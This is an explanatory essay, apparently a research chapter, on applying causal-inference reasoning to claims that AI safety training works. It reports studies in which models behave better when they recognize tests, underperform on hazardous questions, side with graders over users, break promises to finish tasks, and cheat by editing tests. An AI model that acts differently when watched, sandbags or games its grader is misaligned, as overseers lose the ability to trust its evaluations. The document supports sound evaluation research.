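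Each change had looked beneficial individually, but this does not rule out a harmful combination. Suppose a developer makes two changes, A and B. Let Y₀ be the rate of sycophantic answers with neither change, Y_A and Y_B the rates with one of them, and Y_AB the rate with both. The part of the effect that comes from combining them is the interaction:

interaction = Y_AB − Y_A − Y_B + Y₀

If the four rates are 10%, 12%, 12% and 30%, each change adds 2 points alone, but together they add 20. The interaction accounts for 16 of those points. To measure it, the developer has to train all four versions. With three changes, the developer would need eight versions.

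Before the release, OpenAI had run a stronger test, an A/B comparison between a small number of users given the new version and people using the old one. The results suggested that users liked the update. They may well have, but the test measured approval, which flattery can increase. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the figures looked good. The A/B test had missed a problem that became apparent after a few days of ordinary use.

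### Comparing released models

Comparisons of successive releases are often the only evidence outsiders can gather. For example, on September 28, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This result matters to anyone deciding whether to use the model, but it is weak evidence about which part of the training was responsible, because a newer model may be able to carry out attacks that older ones could not. Outsiders can learn more from open models such as OLMo 3 and 3.1, whose developer publishes the training data.

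Comparisons between companies are even weaker evidence. A company that does a lot of safety training may also build more capable models and train them with more compute. If capability or compute raises safety scores, the models of companies that do more safety training will score better even if that training has no effect.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how serious this problem was. They gathered the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and put the tests on a common scale. They then calculated the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most:

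capability of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

Here zᵢ₁ is model i's standardized score on the first test, and the weights w come from principal component analysis. This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the models. Ren and colleagues then checked how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety test.

Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, had a correlation of 0.81 with capability and 0.83 with compute. These are about as high as the correlation between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests (about 0.82). Across these models, TruthfulQA largely measured ability, although researchers had often used it to measure truthfulness or deception. On a test of sycophancy, the correlation with capability was −0.67, meaning that more capable models agreed with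 the user's stated opinion more often. The bias on that test would be in the opposite direction and could hide a real benefit of safety training.

These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined newer models, including their behavior in fictional scenarios that give them a reason to blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to avoid such behavior less often (a correlation of −0.44). With 19 more models included, the correlation shrank to −0.16, but the change might be due to chance. A correction for capability based on one set of models may therefore be wrong for another.

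Small sets of models are especially misleading. Among seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between recognizing harmless actions as harmless and avoiding harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64). Among eighteen, the correlation was close to zero (+0.02). When they drew random sets of seven from the eighteen, a quarter of the sets showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

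Low capability can also look like safety. AgentHarm gives models harmful tasks to carry out with software tools and counts a failed attempt as safe. The safest of the eighteen models was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with one of the lowest scores on a science test, so its safety score may partly reflect incompetence.

Researchers can adjust for capability by predicting each model's safety rank from its capability rank and studying the remainder. After this adjustment, models from different companies still differed. Wang and colleagues estimate that which company developed a model accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation on the blackmail and leaking scenarios, and for more than half on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Something that companies do differently apparently matters, possibly safety training or pretraining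 data, but Wang and colleagues caution that none of these results is causal.

Adjusting for capability can also introduce error if the intervention changes capability. In the pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues, the interventions lowered average scores on seven ability tests by up to 4 percentage points. Comparing only models of equal ability would then match a treated model with an untreated one that had been less capable from the start.

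### Temporality

Hill used temporality to guard against reverse causation, in which the outcome, or an early form of it, brings about the supposed cause. In a comparison between companies, for example, the models with the most safety training could look the worst because their developers added it in response to bad behavior. This cannot happen in a forked run, because the developer chooses which copy to train before the copies' scores differ.

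Even when the order of training is known, a trait may predate the intervention credited with it. Tice and colleagues gave all four of their models identical post-training, which included about 150,000 safety examples, and then tested them with a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behavior. The model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 34% of the time. The model whose pretraining included documents about well-behaved AI did so 9% of the time, the same rate as before post-training. Someone who saw only the second model's final score might credit its safety training, but the difference between the two models came from pretraining.

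A test before the intervention helps, but it can miss a disposition that has had no occasion to appear. In the study by Eshuijs and colleagues, three Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters treated vulnerable users no worse than others before reinforcement learning. By the end, the 4-billion-parameter model exploited vulnerable users more than even the smallest models did, while the two larger Qwen models still exploited them much less. Since the same training affected the models so differently, they must already have differed at the start in some way that the first test did not detect.

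A model can also see descriptions of a test before its safety training. For each of 2,671 test questions, Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents about badly behaved AI and about 2,800 about well-behaved AI. Training on the documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate of misaligned choices on those questions from 45% to 51%, but the rate stayed at 40% on 1,503 other questions for which they had written no documents. Training on the documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate on both sets of questions, with a drop from 40% to 6% on the set without documents.

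Something similar can happen by accident with commercial models. Once researchers publish a safety test, people discuss it online, and the discussion can end up in the pretraining data of later models. A newer model may then score differently on the test only because it was trained on that discussion. A forked run still gives a fair estimate of the later training's effect on that checkpoint, but the effect might differ in a model whose pretraining data did not describe the test.

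Finally, the way harm is measured can change between two measurements. Eshuijs and colleagues compared a language model's harmfulness ratings with those of three human raters. This grader ranked responses about as well as the humans did, but on the two advice tasks it rated them as less harmful on average. If a developer had used human raters before safety training and this grader afterward, harm would have appeared to fall even if the model had not changed. Wang and colleagues report that a second grader ranked models almost identically on blackmail and leaking (0.97), but two graders can agree on order even when one is consistently more lenient. Developers who keep their checkpoints can avoid the problem by retesting the old model with the new grader.

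## When training changes the test result but not the behavior

Suppose a developer trains copies of a checkpoint with and without some safety material, repeats this with twenty seeds, and finds that the models trained on the material lie much less on a test. The training has then caused the drop in lying on the test. But it may have done so by making the models better at recognizing when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The models could then behave well on tests and still lie to real users as often as before.

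None of Hill's nine considerations covers the possibility that a model's score changed because training taught it to recognize tests, and a forked run does not rule this out. Unlike a confounder, test recognition lies on the causal path from the training to the score, so the measured effect of the training includes it. Hill's general question about other explanations covers this possibility, but only if someone thinks of it.

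### The same problem in diet trials

Researchers who study dietary advice give it to one randomly chosen group and not to another, and then usually ask everyone what they eat. As *Assessing Dietary Outcomes in Intervention Studies* explains, the advice can change the answers as well as the diet, because people who have received it may notice more of what they eat or want to appear compliant. If a group's average report is its true average intake plus an average error, then

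reported effect = true effect + (error in the advised group − error in the control group)

Random assignment cannot remove an error that the advice itself produces, because the error is not the same in both groups and so does not cancel out.

The usual remedy is to add a second measure that does not depend on what people say. *Biomarker Validation of Dietary Intervention in Two Multiethnic Populations* describes such checks as an important part of dietary trials, and *Statistical issues related to dietary intake as the response variable* uses a trial of a low-sodium diet in older people to show how to combine a main trial with a smaller calibration study. A second measure can also support a self-reported result. In the trial behind *Differential reporting of fruit and vegetable intake among youth*, researchers compared what participants reported with the levels of carotenoids (plant pigments)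 in their blood. Individual reporting errors were larger in the control group, and the researchers found no sign that the program had changed how the treated group reported. They concluded that reporting error had not biased the result.

The comparison with models is imperfect. A dieter may misreport what they ate, whereas a model that recognizes a test actually behaves better during it, like someone who eats vegetables only when the dietitian visits. The counterpart of the blood sample is a record of the model's behavior in ordinary use, which is harder to obtain than a blood sample.

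### How recognition changes a score

Let q be the share of tests that a model recognizes. Then

measured rate = (1 − q) × (rate when it does not recognize the test) + q × (rate when it does)

In a hypothetical example, a model deceives in 20% of the tests it does not recognize as tests and in 2% of those it does. If it recognizes 10% of tests, the measured deception rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2%. If training raises the share it recognizes to 90%, the measured rate falls to 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%. The developer could report that deception fell by 79%, although the model still deceives in 20% of the tests it does not recognize and 2% of those it does.

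Training can also change behavior and recognition together:

| | Share recognized | Rate when not recognized | Rate when recognized | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 20% | 2% | 18.2% |
| Only recognition changes | 90% | 20% | 2% | 3.8% |
| Behavior improves, recognition rises | 50% | 10% | 2% | 6.0% |
| Behavior worsens, recognition rises | 50% | 30% | 2% | 16.0% |

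In the third case, the training halves deception in tests that the model doesn't recognize as tests, but the score falls by two thirds. In the fourth, the score improves even though the model has become more deceptive when it believes the situation is real.

A developer who knows the measured rate and q can calculate an upper limit on the rate that matters, the rate in unrecognized tests. If the measured rate is 3.8% and q is 0.1, the limit is 3.8% ÷ 0.9, or about 4.2%. If q is 0.9, the limit is 38%.

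The formula leaves out two complications. First, the tests that a model recognizes are probably the cruder ones, so a rise in q changes the mix of tests in each group, which may by itself shift the two rates. Second, recognition comes in degrees. *Eval-suspicion (without full eval-awareness) probably still changes model behavior a lot* argues that even slight suspicion could affect what a model does. The formula would then have to average over levels of suspicion instead of two states.

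### Evidence that models behave differently in tests they recognize

If the two rates are equal, recognition makes no difference to the score. Researchers disagree about how far apart they are.

Aranguri and Bloom (2026), in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, ran open models on about 19 benchmarks. They had another model search each chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, for statements that the situation might be a test. According to Bharadwaj and Kirk's (2026) summary of the results in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, roughly 3–6% of responses contained such a statement, and in those responses models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. Even at the top of both ranges, the direct effect is to raise the overall refusal rate by only about 1 point. The effect could be larger if models also recognize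 tests without saying so.

Aranguri and Bloom also found that the mention rate roughly doubled between the 32-billion-parameter reasoning versions of OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1. The two models share their pretraining and all their later training data, but OLMo 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The comparison is close to a forked run and is good evidence that the extra training raised the mention rate in this model, but it covers only one run.

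Bharadwaj and Kirk used OLMo's published checkpoints to find when the mentions appeared. They gave each checkpoint the same 444 safety prompts, eight times each. At the end of pretraining, only about 1.2% of the chains of thought mentioned a test. The rate rose with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply after direct preference optimization, and then rose by about half during reinforcement learning. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) also found a large rise after reinforcement learning, but on its two benchmarks the rate did not fall at the preceding stage. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) also compared recognition across OLMo's training stages and at different strengths of intervention.

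Models that mention being tested more often need not refuse more often as a result. A request that looks like a test may also be one that models refuse anyway, which would make the request a confounder. Bharadwaj and Kirk therefore compared responses that mentioned testing with responses to the same question that did not. The difference in refusals varied greatly between checkpoints and seemed to grow unevenly during reinforcement learning.

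In a study of "scheming", Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 against covert behavior. Hobbhahn, in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that this training at least doubled how often the model mentioned being in an evaluation, even though the researchers had removed examples with such mentions from the training data. Removing thoughts about evaluation from the model's reasoning made covert behavior more common, and inserting them made it less common. Part of the improvement on their tests therefore probably came from the model recognizing that it was being tested. Covert behavior did not return to its level before training when these thoughts were removed, which could mean that the training also had a real effect, or that the model still recognized the test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

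Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) made similar edits in eight open models and found much smaller effects. They used four benchmarks of 500 items each, covering safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. In one experiment, they inserted a sentence about being evaluated into the chain of thought and compared the result with that of inserting a reflective sentence unrelated to tests. In another, they cut the reasoning off just before it first mentioned a test and had the model regenerate the rest until it no longer mentioned one. They also compared responses that happened to mention a test with responses to the same prompt that did not.

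Knecht and colleagues measured changes with Cohen's ω, for which 0.1 is conventionally a small effect and 0.3 a medium one. Inserting a sentence that mentioned the test a third of the way through the reasoning had an effect of at most 0.06, and removing mentions had an effect of at most 0.12. Answers differed by at most 3.7 percentage points between responses that mentioned the test naturally and those that didn't, mainly on the safety benchmark. No intervention made much difference on the alignment benchmark. The largest pooled effect came from putting the sentence at the start of the reasoning, which moved answers to political questions 11.3 percentage points toward declining to take a side. The researchers suggest that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterward, so the mention reflects the answer instead of causing it.

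Pooling the results hid some differences between models, as most of the change on the safety benchmark came from one model, Qwen3-32B. The models also gave few unsafe answers to begin with, which limits how large an effect any such experiment can find. If a model misbehaves in 2% of the tests it doesn't recognize as tests, recognition can lower that rate by at most 2 percentage points.

Other researchers changed what models know about tests. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how evaluations are designed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites their study as evidence that such knowledge may make models score as safer even when they never mention a test. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told seven open models that they were in an evaluation.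 This tended to reduce false reporting and the use of risky tools that the prompt warned against, though only weakly. It also tended to lower accuracy on hazardous questions compared with harmless ones. A model that underperforms on dangerous subjects when it knows about the test is hiding what it can do, so this drop in accuracy is not an improvement.

### What could reconcile the findings

Knecht and colleagues changed the words in the chain of thought, but recognition may affect behavior without those words. This would explain how Deckenbach and colleagues found safer scores without any mentions.

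Feng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this explanation. In the open model QwQ-32B, they located the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences about being tested and other sentences in the same reasoning. They held 5,000 of these neurons at their ordinary level. The share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 12.6–51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to 1.4% or less. QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests, including in responses that would not have mentioned a test anyway. The loss of these mentions accounted for only 4–10% of the fall in refusals. An experiment that edits only the mentions could therefore find almost no effect even when the related internal activity has a large one.

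But that activity may reflect more than recognition of a test. Feng and colleagues found that the same neurons also contribute directly to refusal. When they preserved this contribution and suppressed the rest of the neurons' activity, about half of the lost refusals returned. So about half of the effect would have occurred even if recognizing a test had no influence on refusal.

Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, removed mentions of testing from models that other training had taught to use Python type hints, optional labels for the kind of data a program handles, more often in tests than in real use. After the researchers eliminated every mention they detected, the gap in type hint use between tests and real use was still 7.0% in one model and 65.3% in another. The behavior was artificial, but the experiment shows that a model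 can keep treating tests differently without mentioning them.

Results may also differ because models suspect different kinds of test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates thoughts such as "the user is testing my ability to follow instructions" from thoughts that the user is testing the model's boundaries. With Qwen3-32B on the Fortress benchmark, compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher with thoughts about ability than with thoughts about boundaries. If a set of tests prompts both kinds of thought, their effects can cancel out in the average.

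Recognizing a test can make a model look worse as well as better. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) used steering, which means adding or subtracting a pattern in a model's internal activity while it works. On one set of harmful tasks, a QwQ model carried out 36.2% without steering, 28.8% when steered away from recognizing a test, and 56.3% when steered toward it, perhaps because it treated the harm as imaginary. A Qwen3 model carried out 20.1% without steering, 22.2% when steered toward recognition, and 41.8% when steered away from it, so an ordinary test could miss about half of that model's risk. The direction of the QwQ effect is the reverse of what Feng and colleagues found, which suggests that the benchmark and the method of intervention matter.

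The experiments suggest that some models behave differently on some tests when they recognize that they are being tested, but nobody can predict the size of the change from another model or from how often the word "test" appears. A developer who claims that safety training reduced deception therefore needs evidence about recognition in that model on that test.

### Why fewer mentions can accompany more recognition

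Developers often report how often a model mentions being in a test, because it is easy to count. Figures for three Claude models show how misleading this can be. AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 in simulated work on AI safety research and compared it with two earlier models. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, the report that accompanied its release, gives the results:

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
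|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated without a question about it | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified a single interaction as a test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picked out the test from a test and a real conversation | 62% | 72% | 80% |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, spontaneous mentions fell by almost four fifths, while recognition on request more than tripled. In the invented example, with rates of 20% and 2%, and without any change in behavior, the measured rate falls from 17.8% to 11.8% if q is the recognition rate on request, but rises from 18.0% to 19.6% if q is the mention rate.

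If a model mentions being tested less often after training, it may recognize fewer tests, it may recognize them without writing about them, or its writing style may have changed. Bharadwaj and Kirk compared responses to 6,735 safety prompts used in two stages of OLMo's training. The example responses for supervised fine-tuning mentioned a test 21% of the time, and the preferred responses in the next stage did so 8% of the time. The model itself also mentioned tests less often during that stage. It may have learned to do this from the preferred responses without becoming worse at recognizing tests. OpenAI also cautions that a model's reasoning about oversight may not stay visible in its chain of thought as training continues.

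The 45.5% figure also differs from q, because a model may identify a test when asked without having thought about it during the task. Donnelly and colleagues point out that the question changes the input, and they treat the mention rate as a lower bound on recognition. The mention rate also depends on the test. Apollo Research examined early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 at about the same time and saw so many mentions of evaluation that it declined to give a formal assessment. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that six measures of recognition in open models were barely correlated. A claim that a model recognizes fewer tests therefore has to specify how recognition was measured.

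### Designs that can separate the two explanations

#### Tests closer to real use

Recognition distorts a score only if it is more common in tests than in real use. Let d be the share of real conversations that the model takes for tests. If it behaves the same way in any situation that it takes for a test, then

rate in real use − measured rate = (q − d) × (rate when not recognized − rate when recognized)

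With q at 0.9 and d at 0.1, the invented model deceives real users 14.4 points more often than the test suggests. With q and d equal, the test is accurate, even if the model suspects a test most of the time. Nor can developers assume that d is zero. When Donnelly and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a sample of real conversations from a public collection, it mentioned that somebody might be evaluating it in 9.5% of them, compared with 7.5% on a standard benchmark of harmful requests. (Some of the people in that collection were probably trying out jailbreaks, so the model may not always have been wrong.)

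AISI has tried to narrow the gap between the two shares. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, working inside an AI company. They compared transcripts from the simulation with records of AISI's own use of Claude Code. On ordinary programming tasks, most models did worse than chance at identifying the simulation, and the best, a preview of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

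The simulation worked less well for the most important tests, which gave models an opportunity to sabotage safety research. The models could still tell these tests from real use. Their explanations often referred to the high stakes and sensitivity of the work, which were mostly absent from the real records. Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable, because many dangerous situations rarely occur in current use. They found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but caution that a model might sabotage research only when confident that it would go unnoticed.

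Ivanov, who also designs such tests, reports making scenarios that models could not distinguish from real use. He adds that some measures to make tests more realistic mostly lead models to write less about being tested, and that the models can still identify the transcripts as tests afterward.

#### Internal interventions on recognition

Researchers can also try to suppress recognition inside both the trained and untrained copies of the model, then repeat the test. If the gap between their results remains, the training probably changed more than recognition, but if it disappears, recognition is the likelier explanation.

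Anthropic used this kind of intervention on the finished Opus 4.6. Its researchers recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing a conversation, and subtracted one recording from the other to get a direction associated with recognizing a test. They then suppressed four such directions in separate runs, using unrelated directions as controls. Suppressing one direction moderately increased misaligned behavior, mostly cooperation with harmful requests and instructions. Suppressing the other three had much smaller effects. Results on tests of deception and sycophancy hardly changed.

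Anthropic offers two interpretations of the increase. The model may be somewhat more likely to help with misuse in real life than its test scores suggest. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model identifies misuse. In that case, it would also consider this with real requests, and the intervention would have disabled a useful safeguard.

The intervention was also incomplete. On a blackmail scenario, it nearly eliminated mentions of a test, but in a fairly large share of responses, a tool that translates internal activity into words still found signs that the model recognized the test. A low rate of misbehavior after such an intervention therefore does not show that the model would behave well if it believed the situation was real. Donnelly and colleagues tested several tools for reading internal activity on a model deliberately trained to recognize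 tests without discussing them, and none was reliable.

A method that works on one model may also fail on another. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried four steering methods from Anthropic's reports on the open model Kimi K2.5. Only one transferred, and it changed harmfulness as well as test recognition. Most outside evaluators cannot run such experiments on commercial models because they cannot see or alter the models' internal activity. Apollo Research (2026) argues that they need this access to make rigorous claims about safety.

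#### Deployment data

Testing a model on records of real use avoids the question of whether a simulation is convincing. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a random sample of 9,000 past requests from its staff to Claude Code and found no sign of sabotage. When a check finds no cases in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3 ÷ n, which here is one in 3,000. This limit assumes that the check would have detected every case and that future requests will resemble the old ones.

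The result is reassuring about routine work, but it does not measure the effect of safety training. Ordinary programming requests seldom give a model reason to sabotage anything, and a copy without that training might also have scored zero. A stronger design would randomly assign real users to a copy with or without the training, as OpenAI randomly assigned users to two versions of GPT-4o. If the training cut deception from 1 conversation in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the developer would need about 47,000 independent conversations with each copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large company has enough conversations, but somebody still has to decide which were deceptive. If a grader wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 honest conversations, it would add about as many false cases as there were real ones with the untrained copy.

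## Strength and dose-response: what large and graded effects show

Hill valued strength because a confounder able to explain a large association should be easy to find, and dose-response because a hidden cause would have to rise with the dose too. Both are arguments against confounding, which a forked run already prevents, so they help most when comparing released models. Large or graded effects are still useful in controlled training, but for other reasons.

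### How strong a confounder would have to be

The E-value puts a number on Hill's argument about strength. As *A First Course in Causal Inference* explains, it starts from the observed risk ratio, RR, which is the rate of the outcome among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed. Suppose that the exposure has no effect and a hidden trait produces the whole association. The trait is *a* times as common among the exposed, and it makes the outcome *b* times as likely. The association is largest if every exposed person has the trait, which makes their rate *b* times the basic rate. Among the unexposed, only a share 1/*a* have it, so their rate is 1 + (*b* − 1)/*a* times the basic rate. Dividing one by the other gives the largest ratio that the trait can produce:

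largest RR = (a × b) ÷ (a + b − 1)

This is always smaller than both *a* and *b*, so a trait that explains away a ratio of 5 needs both links to be stronger than 5. If the two links are equally strong, each has to reach

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In American data from 1958, smokers had 10.73 times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers, which gives an E-value of about 21. To explain this difference entirely, a hidden trait would have to be about 21 times as common among smokers and also raise the risk of lung cancer about 21-fold. If one of these links were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. The lower end of the 95% interval, a ratio of 8.02, has an E-value of 15.5.

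When an exposure seems to protect, the risk ratio is below 1, and one inverts it before calculating the E-value. In an invented example, released models with a certain kind of safety training deceive in 4% of tests and models without it in 20%. The ratio is 0.2, its inverse is 5, and the E-value is 5 + √20, or about 9.5. To explain away this difference, a hidden trait would have to be 9.5 times as common among the models without the training and make deception 9.5 times as likely. If the trait were only 6 times as common, it would have to make deception 25 times as likely. If deception fell only from 20% to 16%, the E-value would be about 1.8, and an ordinary difference in capability or training data might explain the result.

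Whether 9.5 is large depends on which confounders are realistic. Ding suggests taking a measured trait, such as capability, calculating its links to the intervention and the outcome as if it had not been measured, and asking whether an unknown trait could plausibly have stronger links. He knows of no formal justification for this. The E-value also depends on which traits the researchers have already adjusted for, so E-values from two studies are not directly comparable. When a study has few models, the interval matters more than the estimate. If the ratio of 5 had a 95% interval from 1.5 to 17, the E-value for the lower end would be 2.4.

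The E-value measures how strong hidden confounding would have to be to explain away an effect. It is the wrong measure for a forked run, because no hidden trait of the model affected which copy got the training. The fall from 51% to 40% in KnownLieBench has an E-value of only about 1.9, but this is no reason to doubt it. A high E-value can be equally misleading. In the invented case where training only taught a model to recognize tests, measured deception fell from 18.2% to 3.8%, which has an E-value of 9.

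Large effects help a developer rule out chance. In the earlier example with one run per arm, the standard error was 7.3 points. A recipe with no effect would produce a gap of 16 points or more only about 3% of the time, but a gap of 4 points or more over half the time.

### Ratios, differences and small effects

A fall in the deception rate from 20% to 4% has the same ratio and the same E-value as a fall from 0.5% to 0.1%. In a million conversations, the first prevents 160,000 deceptions and the second prevents 4,000. The ratio is useful for judging confounding, but anyone deciding whether the training is worth its cost needs the difference between the rates.

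The two scales can even disagree about confounding. For a trait that a model either has or lacks, *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives a version of the argument for differences:

observed difference = (difference in how common the trait is) × (difference the trait makes to the outcome)

At least one of the two differences must reach √0.16, or 40 points, to explain a 16-point fall. The larger one need only reach √0.004, or about 6 points, to explain a 0.4-point fall. The rare outcome therefore looks well protected against confounding on the ratio scale but poorly protected on the difference scale.

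The ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. If deception falls from 20% to 4%, honest answers rise from 80% to 96%. Counting honest answers gives a ratio of 1.2 and an E-value of 1.7, while counting deceptive ones gives a ratio of 5 and an E-value of 9.5. A developer who quotes a ratio or an E-value should therefore report both underlying rates.

A small effect can be real, and its size may depend more on the setting than on the training. Shimonovich and colleagues illustrate this with two invented populations in which overcrowding contributes to tuberculosis. Overcrowding raises the risk from 20% to 70% in one population but only from 20% to 40% in the other, because the factors that combine with it differ. Similarly, training against flattery will have little effect on a model that seldom flatters. A developer can still establish an effect this small with enough runs, whereas an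 epidemiologist could hardly distinguish it from confounding.

### When a model never fails

Safety training sometimes brings the number of failures in a test to zero. The ratio is then infinite, which sounds like the strongest possible effect but may mean very little. Suppose the true failure rate is *p*. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit from the previous section is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%:

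(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A model that never deceives in 300 trials may therefore deceive about 1% of the time. If the untrained copy deceived in 3 of its 300 trials, the two models could easily have the same rate. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 trials with no detected deception, or about 60,000 if the grader detects only half of all deceptions.

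The trials must also be independent. Running 10 prompts 30 times each gives 300 answers but covers only 10 situations, and all 300 answers come from one model. If a developer trains five models with the same recipe and none turns out badly, solving the equation exactly for *n* = 5 (the shortcut is poor for small numbers) gives an upper limit of 45%, so the recipe could still fail in almost half of training runs.

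### What counts as a dose

Cigarettes per day are an obvious dose. Training offers several, and each changes other things as well:

| Dose | What else changes as it rises |
|---|---|
| Number of safety examples | Total amount of training |
| Share of safety examples in a fixed total | Amount of other data, which falls |
| Training steps | Capability, length of reasoning, knowledge of tests and much else |
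| Weight of a penalty for deception | How much the model gains from doing the task at all |
| Strength of an internal intervention | At high strengths, whether the model works normally |

A training step is one update of the model's parameters. Steps are the most convenient measure of dose because developers already save checkpoints during training, but they are a poor measure because a model that trains for longer learns more of everything its training rewards. If deception falls between step 1,000 and step 10,000, the safety examples may have caused the drop, or the model may simply understand the questions better.

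It is better to vary the share of safety data while keeping the total fixed. For example, a developer could train copies of one checkpoint on 10,000 examples each, of which 0, 100, 500 or 2,000 are safety examples and the rest are ordinary conversations. Every copy then gets the same number of steps and the same compute. One difference remains, because the copy with the most safety data has 2,000 fewer ordinary conversations. An extra copy trained on only 8,000 ordinary conversations would show whether that matters. (Anthropic varied the amount of data in its training against blackmail.)

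The weight of a penalty can have a side effect that looks like success. In reinforcement learning, a developer might use

reward = task score − λ × (deception found by the grader)

where λ is the weight. If λ is very large, the safest way for the model to score well may be to avoid any task in which the grader could find deception. The deception rate would then fall smoothly as λ rose, partly because the model attempted less.

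### How o3 changed during reinforcement learning

The most informative recent study of training steps as a dose is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). It examines reward-seeking, the tendency to do what the grader rewards instead of what users or developers want, in four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was aimed at capability, and the checkpoints had no safety training. Reward-seeking looks the same as good behavior when the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers had to make the grader's rewards conflict with the developers' intentions.

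They did this with synthetic document fine-tuning. One copy of a checkpoint learned from documents in which the grader preferred one Python style, such as double quotation marks, and users preferred the alternative. Another copy learned the reverse. The researchers then compared how often the two copies used double quotation marks:

gap = log[R₁ ÷ (1 − R₁)] − log[R₂ ÷ (1 − R₂)]

R₁ is the rate in the copy that learned that the grader prefers them, and R₂ is the rate in the other copy. A positive gap means the model sided with the grader. The researchers used log-odds because a plain rate near 0% or 100% can't move much further toward that limit. Log-odds are infinite at 0% or 100%, so the researchers added one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, which turns 0 in 300 into 1 in 302. The result therefore depends on the number of trials, since 0 in 3,000 becomes 1 in 3,002,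 a rate about ten times lower.

This required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, covering three style choices and every pairing of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law). Averaged over 14 programming tests, the gap grew from the earliest to the latest checkpoint whenever the grader was one of the two parties, and this growth is very unlikely to be due to chance. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python exercises, but results on some other tests were mixed. In tasks with an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

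The researchers also tested honesty, with documents in which the grader rewarded either completing the task or being honest and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, and then could complete its programming task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates of promise-breaking:

| What the model had learned about the grader | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
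|---|---|---|
| It rewards completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| It rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

With more training, the difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 points. Promise-breaking fell from 24% to 9% in models that expected a reward for honesty, but more than doubled in models with the other belief. A developer who tested only the first group might have reported that the training made the model more honest.

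Comparing beliefs at a single checkpoint is a proper experiment, but comparing checkpoints gives weaker evidence because so much else changed during the run. For example, later checkpoints mentioned the content of the documents more often, with the share rising from roughly 1% to 11% among the longest chains of thought in ten of the tests. A later checkpoint might have followed the grader more because it remembered the documents better. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only responses in which the model recalled the preferences correctly. The gap still grew, although on those ten tests this left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses. It also grew when they compared responses of similar length, and when they used plain rates instead of log-odds.

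The paper did not test whether a model that becomes a better programmer also comes to associate code more closely with graders, but it suggests testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide. All four checkpoints come from one run, so a chance event early in training would have affected every later checkpoint.

A further comparison, of two models before and after reinforcement learning, makes it more likely that this training was responsible. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two open models with reinforcement learning until they cheated by editing the tests for their programs. On short Python exercises, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Two levels of training are too few to show the shape of a dose-response curve.

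### Training stages and steering strengths in OLMo

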